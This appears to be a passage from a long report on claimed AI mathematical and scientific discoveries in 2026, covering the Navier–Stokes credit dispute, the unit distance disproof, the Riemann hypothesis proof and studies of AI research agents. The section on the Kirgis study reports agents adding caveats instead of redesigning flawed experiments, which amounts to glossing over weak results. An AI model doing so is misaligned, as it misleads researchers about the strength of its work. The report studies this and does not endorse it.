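The public evidence doesn't settle the matter either. OpenAI didn't need a leak to choose the forced problem, because versions C and D are in the official problem statement and OpenAI says it assigned all four. Any resemblance between the two groups' proofs would also be weak evidence of copying, since both drew on work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. But the differences OpenAI mentions don't rule out influence, because a model can use an idea from a draft to prove something else.

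Even if the drafts reached the training data, they could hardly have contained the finished result. When OpenAI contacted the pair, they had solved the forced Euler problem and believed they had a blowup for an easier version of Navier–Stokes, but had not yet verified it in Lean. The construction still had to be made to work with ordinary viscosity. The drafts could have supplied part of the method, perhaps including the crucial idea for keeping the force smooth.

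The rumour may also have helped. It contained no mathematics that OpenAI has acknowledged, but it suggested that current methods could solve a Millennium problem, and this was one of the company's two stated reasons for trying. Mathematicians give each other such hints all the time. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) identified a more practical consequence of the dispute. Researchers who use commercial models have to decide whether to trust an AI company with unpublished work when that company may be competing with them.

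### What people contributed

People had posed the problem, and OpenAI's researchers made decisions that a research director would normally make. They chose the problems, added the easier Euler question, judged from its solution that Navier–Stokes was the most promising, and moved their resources to it. They also encouraged variety among the groups and arranged for them to share their findings.

OpenAI says the insights it passed between groups came from the agents, so the researchers may have contributed no ideas about fluids. However, *The Positive Defect Problem* points out that the published papers describe no method. OpenAI says it offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all its prompts, but its announcement includes no complete record that would let other mathematicians see how much guidance the agents received. The announcement also doesn't describe a run in which the agents had no help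 after the start. Without such a run, nobody can say whether the intervention saved a few hours or was necessary for the proof.

The Euler result is better evidence of independent work, because OpenAI describes no redirection or sharing between groups before the agents solved it. OpenAI tried all six open Millennium problems and announced a solution to one, but it moved agents off the other five within days, so those five attempts were not a fair test of what the system could do.

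A later paper complicates any comparison with people. On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster posted a 79-page paper, written with heavy use of AI, which claims that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* calls this result stronger than OpenAI's. If correct, it would settle the question OpenAI left open, and it would also solve the forced problem, because a force of zero is smooth.

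They used the method that most of the field had expected to work. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, explains that they used a computer to build an approximate flow that repeats its own shape at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution exists nearby. The proof has a Lean version, but when the paper appeared its authors had not released the numerical data file that a key step depends on, so outsiders could not fully check it. If the proof holds up, two people working with AI will have overtaken OpenAI's 10,000 agents in about eleven weeks. AI would also have contributed heavily to both results, so neither would show what people or machines can do alone.

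### Why mathematicians had learned little

Mathematicians want a proof to explain why something is true, and OpenAI's paper did this badly. James Maynard of the University of Oxford told NPR that extracting any human understanding from it had been very difficult. Javier Gómez-Serrano, a mathematician at Brown University who uses AI in his own research, said the paper "is not written for humans" but thought it could help the field after serious rewriting.

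Understanding the proof matters more than usual here because the theorem has little direct use. Real fluids are made of molecules, so a singularity in an idealised fluid does not change how anyone designs an aircraft. Buckmaster told NPR that deeper insight into the equations would likely provide new tools for understanding complicated flows, which could in time improve models of turbulence and lift. Knowing only that a blowup exists does not provide those tools.

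This problem also occurs outside OpenAI. Buckmaster described the first AI-written proof that Alpöge sent him as the most horrendous he had ever read, and called the Euler paper that they published in September "AI slop". They had wanted to spend weeks making it readable, but published early because of what they had heard about OpenAI. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, observed that researchers were now using Lean as a time-stamp to claim a theorem before writing an explanation of it.

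People can close the gap if they work at it. By 20 November, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had a proof of the unforced Euler blowup that Tao calls human-readable. They again wrote it with heavy AI assistance and checked it in Lean. Tao described their Navier–Stokes paper as readable only in a technical sense, though its general strategy was clear. OpenAI responded to the criticism in September by setting up an independent group of mathematicians to help review and share its results. It said the group would not advise it on how fast to pursue new results.

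### Which kinds of newness the case supports

The forced Navier–Stokes blowup theorem is almost certainly new. Nobody had published a proof, and the two people suspected of having one turned out to have solved a different problem. The theorem was therefore also new to the model's corpus, whether or not the corpus included their drafts. Even elaborate retrieval can't explain the result, because at least the final steps were not available.

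It is harder to establish whether the ideas inside the proof are new. The layered construction came from Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa, and no one has proved that the agents worked out for themselves how to keep the force smooth. Specialists could make progress on this question by comparing the two groups' proofs step by step with the earlier papers. They would first have to understand the 166 pages and then separately examine the proof that Lean checked.

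## What AI systems have newly proved in mathematics

AI systems proved many new theorems in 2026 besides the Navier–Stokes result. Most are too recent or too long for anyone to say how much of their content is original. The best exception is from May, when an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. Specialists have followed every step of that proof and traced the origins of most of its ideas, so they can say fairly precisely what the model added to existing mathematics.

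### The unit distance problem

Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a square grid with spacing 1, almost every point has a neighbour to its right and another above it, so there are about 2*n* pairs. Erdős got more pairs by using a longer distance. In a large grid, most points have 12 others at distance 5: four along the grid lines and eight at offsets such as 3 across and 4 up. That gives about 6*n* pairs, and shrinking the grid to a fifth of its size turns those distances into 1.

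At a distance of √1,105, each point has 32 partners, because 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17 is a sum of two squares in four different ways. Each further prime of the right kind doubles the number of partners but also lengthens the distance, which requires a much larger grid. The number of pairs per point therefore keeps growing, but more slowly than any fixed power of *n*. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better, meaning that for any ε above zero, the number of pairs is below *n*^(1+ε) once *n* is large enough. The best proven upper limit, about *n*^(4/3), dates from 1984.

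OpenAI's model found arrangements of *n* points with more than *n*^(1+ε) pairs exactly one unit apart, for one fixed ε. In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) give a shortened proof and their opinions of it. The proof treats the point (*a*, *b*) as the complex number *a* + *bi*. Adding a complex number of absolute value 1 to a point moves it exactly one unit, so the aim is to find as many of these numbers as possible.

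The unit steps come from splitting primes into factors. Among numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are integers, 5 is no longer prime, because 5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*). Dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4*i*)/5, which has absolute value 1. Either factor can be chosen for each prime that splits this way, so each additional prime multiplies the number of combinations. But a prime splits into only two factors in Erdős's grid, so he needed more and larger primes to get more unit steps.

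Algebraic number theory studies number systems called number fields, which mathematicians make by adding roots such as √5 and √13 to the ordinary fractions. In a large field, a single prime can split into many factors, so the model kept the primes fixed and used an infinite sequence of larger and larger fields. In the shortened proof, one prime, 101, is enough. Each number in these fields still corresponds to a point in the plane, so the construction answers Erdős's question.

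Larger fields usually spread their numbers out more thinly, though, which could cancel the gain. Golod and Shafarevich's 1964 theorem provides a sequence of fields that limits this thinning. If *f* measures the size of the field, the construction has at most *A*^*f* points and about *B*^*f* pairs, where *A* and *B* are fixed and *B* is slightly larger. So *n* points give at least about *n*^(log *B*/log *A*) pairs, and this exponent stays above 1 however large the field is. In the shortened proof the exponent is about 1 + 6 × 10⁻³⁸. That refutes the conjecture, though the difference would only show in sets of points too large to draw.

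Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote the commentary, explained why people had missed this. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one larger field and take more and more points from it. But every choice of field gives Erdős's bound again, so there is no sign that changing fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample using many fields of limited size. He had thought of letting the size grow, but found the idea daunting. Most other people had been trying to prove the conjecture, since Erdős always believed it.

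### What the experts thought of the proof

The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, without human help after it received the problem. People then used Codex to improve the write-up, and the nine mathematicians checked and simplified the argument.

The Fields Medallist Timothy Gowers at first mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture. He spent an evening considering whether it might soon be "all over for mathematicians", and was relieved to learn that the model had instead found a counterexample. He thought a proof would have needed a major new idea, but he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

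Gowers then estimated how hard the problem was by asking how many hints an expert would have needed. One hint would be to look for a counterexample, and another to generalise the grid. Sawin suggested a third, to use larger and larger fields while keeping the primes small. Gowers guessed that the complete list would be fairly short, and much shorter than for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's proof on a related problem. Still, he would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. He wrote that no earlier AI proof had come close to that standard.

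Daniel Litt checked the proof at OpenAI's request. He called it the first result by an AI working alone that he found exciting in itself, rather than as a sign of what was coming. He compared it to the short, clever solutions that have been found for a few well-known problems. He suggested that people may overlook such solutions because they hold a wrong belief or specialise in the wrong field.

Melanie Matchett Wood thought that the nine experts would have found a counterexample if they had spent as much time looking for one as they spent on the model's proof. But nobody had a reason to bring them together for that. If she is right, the model succeeded by pursuing an approach that was within human ability but seemed unpromising. The conclusion is still new, but the proof is weak evidence that the model can reason in ways that people cannot. Wood also complained that the model's paper did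 not properly cite closely related work.

Within about a week, the mathematician Sawin had improved on the result, raising the power to 1.014114 in *An explicit lower bound for the unit distance problem* (2026). He estimates that this adds roughly 1% more pairs each time the number of points doubles, according to The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed*. There is still a large gap between this power and the upper bound of 4/3. Because of the new interest, Senger published unfinished work from 2015–2021 in *An incomplete attack on the upper bound of the unit distance problem* (2026). Other researchers adapted the model's technique a week after the announcement and disproved another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

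Computer checks also followed. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a 14,831-line Lean version that assumes two older theorems without proof. On 26 June, Boris Alexeev of OpenAI announced a version, written by ChatGPT under his direction, that assumes only the axioms of mathematics. A specialist quoted on the links site skybrian wrote that formalising some of the number theory involved had seemed like a fantasy a year earlier.

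### The Jacobian conjecture and Astra's ten problems

In July, an AI system found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. The conjecture concerns rules that use polynomials to turn one list of numbers into another, such as the rule that turns (*x*, *y*) into (*x* + *y*², *y*). Another polynomial rule can undo this one by subtracting *y*². The conjecture was that a polynomial rule can always be undone by another if a certain determinant, which measures how the rule stretches space near each point, has the same nonzero value everywhere. Mathematicians had looked for a counterexample for decades, but checking one is routine. A computer can calculate the determinant and confirm that the rule sends two different points to the same place, so nothing can undo it. This check proves that the conjecture is false, but it doesn't show how much the person using the AI contributed.

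In August, OpenAI announced that an internal version of GPT-6 Astra had solved ten open problems. One concerns points that are all joined to each other by coloured lines. With two colours, six points are enough to guarantee a triangle whose sides are all the same colour. With three colours, it takes 17. Astra proved that the number of points needed grows faster than exponentially as colours are added. Other results concerned sphere packing, error-correcting codes and group theory.

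According to OpenAI's account, reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, finding the ten solutions took about $2,000 of computing at the prices of Sol, an earlier model. People prepared the manuscripts with Astra, which then wrote a Lean version of each argument. One commentator pointed out that both Sol and Anthropic's Fable had since proved one of the ten results in ordinary chats, which suggests that part of the achievement was asking the question. But those later attempts had an advantage, because whoever set the problem may have known that a proof was within reach.

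One of the ten results extends earlier work by Henry Yuen, who discussed it in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. He presumed that the proof was correct because it had a Lean version, but said he needed time to digest it. The proof starts where his own paper left off and gets past the limits of his method with techniques that he thought were probably known to specialists in other fields. As in the unit distance proof, the model combined known tools that people working on the problem had not combined. Yuen found OpenAI's record of the model's reasoning opaque, with an unexplained leap at an important step.

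### The October releases

OpenAI gave its models about 4,000 problems and, on 6 October, released 722 manuscripts containing 372 families of results. Of the results, 127 came with Lean code. Specialists have to read the rest, and few fields have enough specialists to do so quickly.

Three larger claims followed on 26 October. Dir.bg's *OpenAI твърди, че AI модели са решили трудни задачи в математиката* reports OpenAI's claim that its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which limits how long waves can stay sharply focused. A proof of it would also prove the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how small a set can be if it contains a needle pointing in every direction. Mathematicians proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions only in 2025, and OpenAI claims a proof in every dimension.

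The second claim is that the Exponential Time Hypothesis is false. The hypothesis concerns puzzles with *n* yes-or-no unknowns and many conditions, each involving three of the unknowns. Trying every combination takes 2^*n* steps. Faster methods exist, but under the hypothesis, every method needs at least about *c*^*n* steps, for some fixed *c* above 1. Hundreds of papers use this assumption to argue that other problems have no fast solution. If it is false, those arguments fail, but that doesn't provide a fast method for any of the problems.

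OpenAI published both proofs with Lean versions. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who first formulated the hypothesis, agreed to lead a review of the disproof with Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

The third claim concerns Yang–Mills theory, which is part of the foundation of particle physics. One of the Millennium Prize Problems is to prove that the theory exists, meaning that it has a sound mathematical basis, and that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. OpenAI says its model proved that the theory exists. But Hindustan Times reported that the company withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. In early November, the proof was still unreleased, so outsiders could not check it.

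### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician involved in the Navier–Stokes dispute, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most thoroughly checked result of the autumn. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, implies that prime numbers are spread out about as evenly as they could be. A standard formula gives an estimate of 78,628 primes below one million, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error in this estimate never grows much faster than the square root of the upper limit of the count.

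Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes how Alpöge and Claude divided the work. Alpöge started from a 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler branch of mathematics. That proof uses a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers. Alpöge says that he found a substitute, a chain of transformations, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He credits Claude with the crucial steps and admits that he is not yet an expert in them. The only account of who did what comes from Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

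The proof can be checked without relying on Alpöge's account. He published it as 17 million lines of Lean, and a day later *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it. Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics for Lean, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's final theorem is exactly this statement, so he and Claude had not proved something easier by mistake. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, also accepted the proof, so a bug in one checker could not explain the result.

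unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT confirmed that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. The proof also covers a generalised version of the hypothesis, for a family of functions related to Riemann's, but not the broadest versions. The mismatch that Bastounis and colleagues found in the Navier–Stokes proof can't occur here, because Alpöge has not published a written proof that the Lean code could contradict.

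### The late November claims and an unnoticed result

On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains it with a two-by-two grid of numbers, *a* and *b* above *c* and *d*. The determinant of the grid is *ad* − *bc*, and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For a 13-by-13 grid, each has more than six billion terms when written out in full. The determinant has a well-known shortcut, but Valiant conjectured that no comparable shortcut exists for the permanent.

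Anthropic's proof appeared about six hours before OpenAI's, according to РБК-Україна's *Прорив після 47 років пошуків*, and the two differ in approach. OpenAI's proof is therefore probably not a copy of Anthropic's, which suggests that more than one company's models could prove the result. Both proofs have Lean versions, but Anthropic warned in its documentation that "No human mathematician has checked the proof."

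OpenAI published nine more papers the next day, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*. In one, OpenAI claims to settle how fast a computer can multiply two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers, called matrices. The textbook method takes about *n*³ steps, so doubling *n* multiplies the number of steps by eight. OpenAI claims that the best possible methods take about *n*^2.25 steps, so doubling *n* multiplies the number by only about 4.8. Kasanmascheff's *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* reports a contradictory claim by the mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun that the power is 2.

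OpenAI's paper argues by contradiction. If matrix multiplication were any faster, one could combine many circuits that check lists for repeated items into an impossibly small one. To prove that impossible, the paper needs a minimum size for such circuits. Ryan Williams and Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University noticed that this minimum was a major result in its own right. A circuit that checks a list of length *n* needs at least *n*(log *n*)^*a* logic gates, where *a* is some positive number. This is only slightly more than proportional to *n*, but nobody since the early 1970s had been able to prove even that much for general circuits on a comparable problem, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*.

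OpenAI had not announced this as a discovery, and Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone at the company had noticed it. He thinks it could be more important than anything OpenAI's models had solved before, according to Infobae's *Una IA de OpenAI resolvió sin darse cuenta un problema de informática* (2026), which summarises a *New Scientist* report of 4 December. The result is less certain than those described above. Go Check Yourself's self-published *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) found that OpenAI's Lean code proves the minimum for a different kind of network, not for ordinary circuits. The audit offers a Lean proof connecting the two, but lists human peer review as still to be done.

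### Counting the attempts

A list of successes doesn't show how often these systems fail. Litt observed that the best results by AI working alone had come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. If two companies' systems can each solve 3% of open problems, the company that tries 68 will have about two results to announce, and the one that tries 4,000 will have about 120. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said the company had tried Astra on other major problems without success, so the ten in its August announcement were not all it had attempted.

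Where the number of attempts is known, success rates are low. The 372 families of results in OpenAI's October release amount to about 9% of the problems posed, though a family is not quite the same as a solved problem. FrontierMath Erdős, a set from the research group Epoch AI, contains 68 of Erdős's open problems. Astra solved two of them (3%) within a fixed budget and five (7%) across all attempts. This difference shows that a success rate also depends on how much computing each attempt gets.

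These rates are hard to compare. Experts have failed for decades to solve some open problems, while others have had almost no attention, so 9% of one list may be less impressive than 3% of another. Lists also get harder as people remove the problems that AI has solved. And none of these rates shows whether AI is better than people, because a list of open problems includes only those that people have not solved, so the human score is automatically zero. First Proof had the opposite bias, since its human score was automatically 100%. A fairer comparison would fix a list in advance, count how many problems people and AI each solve during the same year, and record what each side spent.

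A success rate is more useful for tracking progress on a fixed list of problems, such as FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch's set of important research questions. The Decoder reported in August that AI had solved two of these but none in the two hardest categories, and that the six unsolved Millennium problems were as far beyond AI as beyond people. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof the following month, so even a correct count of failures can quickly become outdated.

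Wood also noted that published successes leave out the cases where an AI's claimed proof was wrong. If specialists have to find those errors without Lean's help, the system may take more of their time than it saves.

### Proofs that nobody understands yet

Some mathematicians see the models mainly as a new research tool. Abhishek Saha of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in The Decoder, considers the best models at least as good as a solid and tireless PhD student in his area. He used GPT-5.5 Pro to do routine work in one day that would previously have taken weeks. Arul Shankar, one of the nine who examined the unit distance proof, went further and concluded that models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them through.

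The main objection is that a solution may explain very little. Thomas Bloom asks whether an AI proof has taught people something about the problem. He cautiously concluded that the unit distance proof had, because it showed that number theory is more relevant to such questions than people had suspected. But it did not introduce the new geometric tools that a proof of the conjecture would probably have required.

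A group of Fields medallists wrote a letter objecting to solutions that come without understanding, though accounts differ on how many signed it. OpenAI's answer to such criticism has been an independent group of mathematicians, set up in September, but many people at a Royal Society meeting on 29 October were not satisfied. Hindustan Times reported that they criticised AI companies for releasing almost impenetrable papers and keeping details secret. Kevin Buzzard, a Lean specialist at Imperial College London, said the companies were doing only one part of the job.

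Terence Tao expects mathematicians to go from having too few proofs to having too many, but thinks they will still have to decide which results matter, explain them and fit them into wider theories. Gowers is more worried. He fears that if fewer people spend years becoming experts, the literature could grow enormously with nobody left who really understands it. GPT 5.6 Pro has twice solved, at the first attempt, a problem on which he had spent considerable time. Kirwin Hampshire, a mathematician, thinks reassurances like Tao's are self-deception and argues that creating new mathematics is what gave the work its meaning. Aaronson, in *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, calls 2026 "pretty clearly the last year" of research in mathematics and theoretical computer science as people have known it.

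The Riemann proof shows that AI can now prove a theorem before mathematicians understand the argument. Alpöge released only the Lean code because the machine-written draft in ordinary mathematical language was more than 250,000 pages long. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has posted a draft guide to the methods, and Alpöge says he intends to understand the argument and write it up properly.

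People can still use a theorem whose proof they don't understand. Many results in number theory assume the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Those that need only the version Alpöge and Claude proved no longer depend on an unproved assumption. But mathematicians need to understand a method to use it on a new problem. They could do that within a week of the unit distance proof because its main argument takes only a few pages.

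## New findings in the experimental sciences

When Lean accepts a proof, mathematicians can be almost certain that the formal theorem is true. No program can check in the same way whether a drug will kill cancer cells. Experimental scientists have to check their claims with experiments, which can be slow and expensive and can give wrong results.

Slow testing matters because a search requires many attempts. A laboratory that tested one hypothesis a week would need 192 years to test 10,000.

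Experimental errors can also produce false discoveries. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 hypotheses, of which 50 are true, and a laboratory tests them all. Its experiment detects 80% of the real effects but also reports an effect for 5% of the false hypotheses. The laboratory will have about 40 true positives and 48 false ones, so more than half of its apparent discoveries will be wrong. Repeating the experiment on those 88 would leave about 32 true results and two or three false ones, but only if the errors are independent. A contaminated batch of cells, for example, could produce the same false result twice.

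An experiment may also test something narrower than what people want to know. Compound K might kill the fungus in a dish but fail in a field, where rain washes the compound off the leaves.

Laboratories can test only a few of the hypotheses that AI models can produce, so someone has to choose which ones to test. Much of the evidence about AI in these sciences is therefore about how good its hypotheses look before anyone tests them.

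### How scientists rate AI ideas

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of this kind. The researchers collected 121,640 preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. About two-thirds were in biology and a fifth in medicine, with the rest in social science and chemistry. The researchers used a language model to extract each paper's puzzle, background and hypotheses. They removed any background that revealed the hypotheses, then had 26 models propose hypotheses of their own.

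Scientists were each invited to judge five AI-generated hypotheses about the puzzle in their own paper. The 6,749 who responded returned 25,139 sets of ratings on how novel, feasible and likely to be true each hypothesis was, and how willing they would be to adopt it.

Bao and colleagues found that the 19 models that answered without reasoning at length tended to propose similar hypotheses, a pattern they call a "hivemind". Asking ten such models for ideas therefore gives much less variety than asking ten independent people. Reasoning models proposed a wider range of hypotheses, but the team could not establish whether that range was wider or narrower than the scientists' own.

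Every model was less likely than the scientists to propose that something has no effect, even with web search. Bao and colleagues think this is because researchers seldom publish such results, so models have few examples to learn from. Much of what scientists know about failed approaches is in laboratory notebooks or their heads. If three laboratories had tried compound K and given up without publishing, a model trained on every published paper might still recommend it.

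The scientists' willingness to adopt an idea also depended about two and a half times as much on how probable it seemed as on how novel it seemed. They favoured ideas that resembled their own, although they rated those as less novel. The preference for probable ideas was strongest in biology and medicine, perhaps because failed experiments cost more there. The people best placed to test an AI idea that is both new and correct could therefore be reluctant to adopt it.

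These ratings can't show how many of the ideas were true, because nobody tested the ideas. They also can't show whether AI has better ideas than people, because the scientists rated only AI ideas. Only five of the 26 were ordinary reasoning models, the type most relevant to current systems.

AI models were poor substitutes for the scientists in judging the ideas. Bao and colleagues asked three AI systems to rate the ideas on the same scales, and none had a correlation with the scientists' ratings above 0.35 (1 would be perfect agreement). The systems gave most ideas similar, fairly good scores. The team then trained a smaller model on the scientists' ratings. When shown two biology ideas, it picked the one the scientist had found more novel 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A model can therefore learn some of what scientists like, but it will also learn their preference for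 ideas like their own.

In an earlier study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si and colleagues, 2024), specialists in language technology rated AI and human experts' ideas on a ten-point scale. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84. The difference is less than half a standard deviation, so many of the human ideas scored higher than many of the AI ones. One of the AI ideas was the "resonance graph" proposal, which Gupta and Pruthi later traced to a published paper.

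In a 2025 follow-up, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si's team recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas. Each spent more than 100 hours, and reviewers then judged the resulting papers without knowing whether a person or an AI had proposed the idea. The reviewers could now see whether the methods worked, and scores for the AI ideas fell much more than scores for the human ones, so the AI ideas lost their earlier advantage. High ratings for untested ideas are therefore weak evidence that a model can make discoveries.

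### Test questions and simulated projects

*Evaluating Large Language Models in Scientific Discovery* (Song, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared models' knowledge with their performance in research projects. For the first level of the test, called the Scientific Discovery Evaluation, specialists chose research projects they cared about and broke them into 43 common tasks. One is to work out a molecule's structure from its NMR spectrum, a record of how its atoms respond to radio waves in a magnetic field. The team wrote or collected 1,125 questions on these tasks.

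The best models scored 75% in materials science, 71% in biology, and 60% in both chemistry and physics. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 86% on GPQA-Diamond, a widely used set of difficult science questions. The new questions may just be harder, so this gap doesn't prove that discovery needs an ability that ordinary science tests miss. The differences between tasks are more informative. GPT-5 scored 85% on planning how to make a molecule but only 23% on working out structures from NMR spectra, so a chemist who needed both could not rely on its average score.

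At the second level, models worked on eight projects in which they proposed a hypothesis, received the results of a computer simulation that tested it, and used them to make a better proposal. In one project, the model had to search 1.37 million compounds, each a metal atom with other molecules attached, for the one whose electrons would shift most easily in an electric field. GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1 all found the best compound within 100 suggestions. A hundred random picks would have about a 1 in 13,700 chance of including it.

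The same models had done badly on questions about compounds of this kind. They apparently didn't need to know much about the compounds in advance, because they could learn from the simulation which direction to go. Conversely, models that did well on questions about individual reactions often failed to combine reactions into a valid route for making a molecule. Test scores were therefore an unreliable guide to how a model would do in a project.

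The search produced no new fact about the metal compounds, because Song and colleagues already knew which one on their list was best. The project also used a simulation that could check candidates quickly and easily, like FunSearch's scoring program, but a simulation can be wrong about a real compound or give a high score to one that nobody can make. Still, the project shows that models from 2025 could search efficiently when the feedback was good.

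### Two research projects from start to finish

AI research can test whether agents can do science faster than biology can, because its experiments run on computers and can give results within hours. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers behind those papers to grade the results. As with First Proof's sealed problems, the agents could not look up the answers. But these questions were open-ended, so the agents had to decide what evidence would answer them.

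One paper was about the personas a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when new data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was designed for. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on calls to the model, additional computing for experiments, and web access.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken software, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People fixed one bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but contributed no research ideas. The graders still rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale.

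The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the researchers had first considered, but abandoned their most ambitious ones within ten hours, after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. In the project on tables, the agent tried a few possible warning signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no signal of that kind would. The grader, Viet Nguyen, called this conclusion "a huge leap".

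The agents also asked other AI systems to review their drafts. These systems found many of the faults that the human graders later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to their claims when they needed to redesign the experiments. Faster experiments alone would not have solved this problem, because the agents had time for more experiments and finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, but didn't choose the experiments they needed.

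The agents did not appear to be cheating. They usually started with more impressive claims and dropped them when the evidence went against those claims. One agent also produced a minor result that interested the graders. It trained a model on text with the style of harmful answers but not the harm, and the model's behaviour did not become harmful more broadly.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the submissions, had answered the questions themselves in a different way, and had co-written the evaluation. These are reasons to distrust a narrow rejection, but neither rejection was narrow. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and found nearly all the same failures. Both models are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the results may already understate what agents can do.

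Blind review by strangers would avoid some of these biases, but it is unreliable in other ways. When two committees at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, judged the same papers, the results implied that a second review would reject about half of the accepted ones. Developers can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the successes. In 2025, one of three papers by the AI system AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop. That is an achievement, but it doesn't show that the system can reliably do good research.

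### Google's Co-Scientist

Laboratories have tested some biological hypotheses proposed by AI. Google's Co-Scientist is a group of agents built on the company's Gemini models. A scientist describes a research goal, and some agents propose hypotheses while others criticise them, look for supporting literature and revise them. An agent also compares the hypotheses in a tournament, and the winners gain rating points, as in chess.

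Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe three biomedical problems on which researchers used it:

| Problem | What Co-Scientist proposed | Evidence for the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer | Existing drugs, alone or in combination | Some killed cancer cells in the laboratory at doses that patients could take |
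| Liver fibrosis, or scarring | New targets for drugs that affect how genes are switched on and off | Treatments aimed at them reduced scarring in small lab-grown models of the human liver |
| How certain pieces of DNA spread between bacterial species | The DNA uses parts of many different viruses | Experiments that the researchers had already done but not published |

The cancer result is new if nobody had proposed those drugs for this disease, but many drugs that kill cancer cells in a dish fail in patients. Specialists also guided Co-Scientist and chose which of its proposals to test first, so the successes don't show how often its hypotheses are right.

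The bacterial case is a better test of inference. Some DNA in bacterial chromosomes can move into other bacteria inside a protein shell. It carries the genes for the shell, but to enter a new cell it also needs a tail, which it takes from a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Most phages can infect only a few kinds of bacteria, so José Penadés, Tiago Costa and their colleagues wanted to know how the same DNA had reached many species. They found that the shells can use tails from different phages, which lets the DNA enter different bacteria. Before publishing this, they asked Co-Scientist how the DNA had spread so widely, and it proposed the same explanation.

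But much of the answer was already in print. A 2023 paper by Penadés and other researchers had reported that this DNA takes tails from phages to spread. Co-Scientist still had to infer that the tails could come from phages with different hosts, and that this would explain the DNA's wide range. Penadés told *New Scientist* that the pieces had all been published separately and that the system had put them together.

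If that is right, the explanation was new to the corpus, because no document stated it. But it was already known elsewhere, and it was a fairly short step from the published facts. The researchers had also chosen a question that they knew had an interesting answer. Swanson made a similar connection between fish oil and Raynaud's, but he had to find two separate literatures and notice that they were related.

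*Nature* received the Co-Scientist manuscript in March 2025 and accepted it nearly 14 months later. Peer review made the claims more credible, but the paper still lacks a success rate for the system's hypotheses. Gottweis and colleagues say that large-scale testing is infeasible because laboratory work takes too much time and money. They measured the system's progress partly by the tournament ratings, which rose as the agents used more computing. A language model produced those ratings, so the increase shows that the model rated later hypotheses higher, but not whether more of them were true. In a small study, specialists gave Co-Scientist's proposals on 11 research goals average scores of 3.64 out of 5 for novelty and 3.09 for impact, though these scores have the same limits as other ratings of untested ideas.

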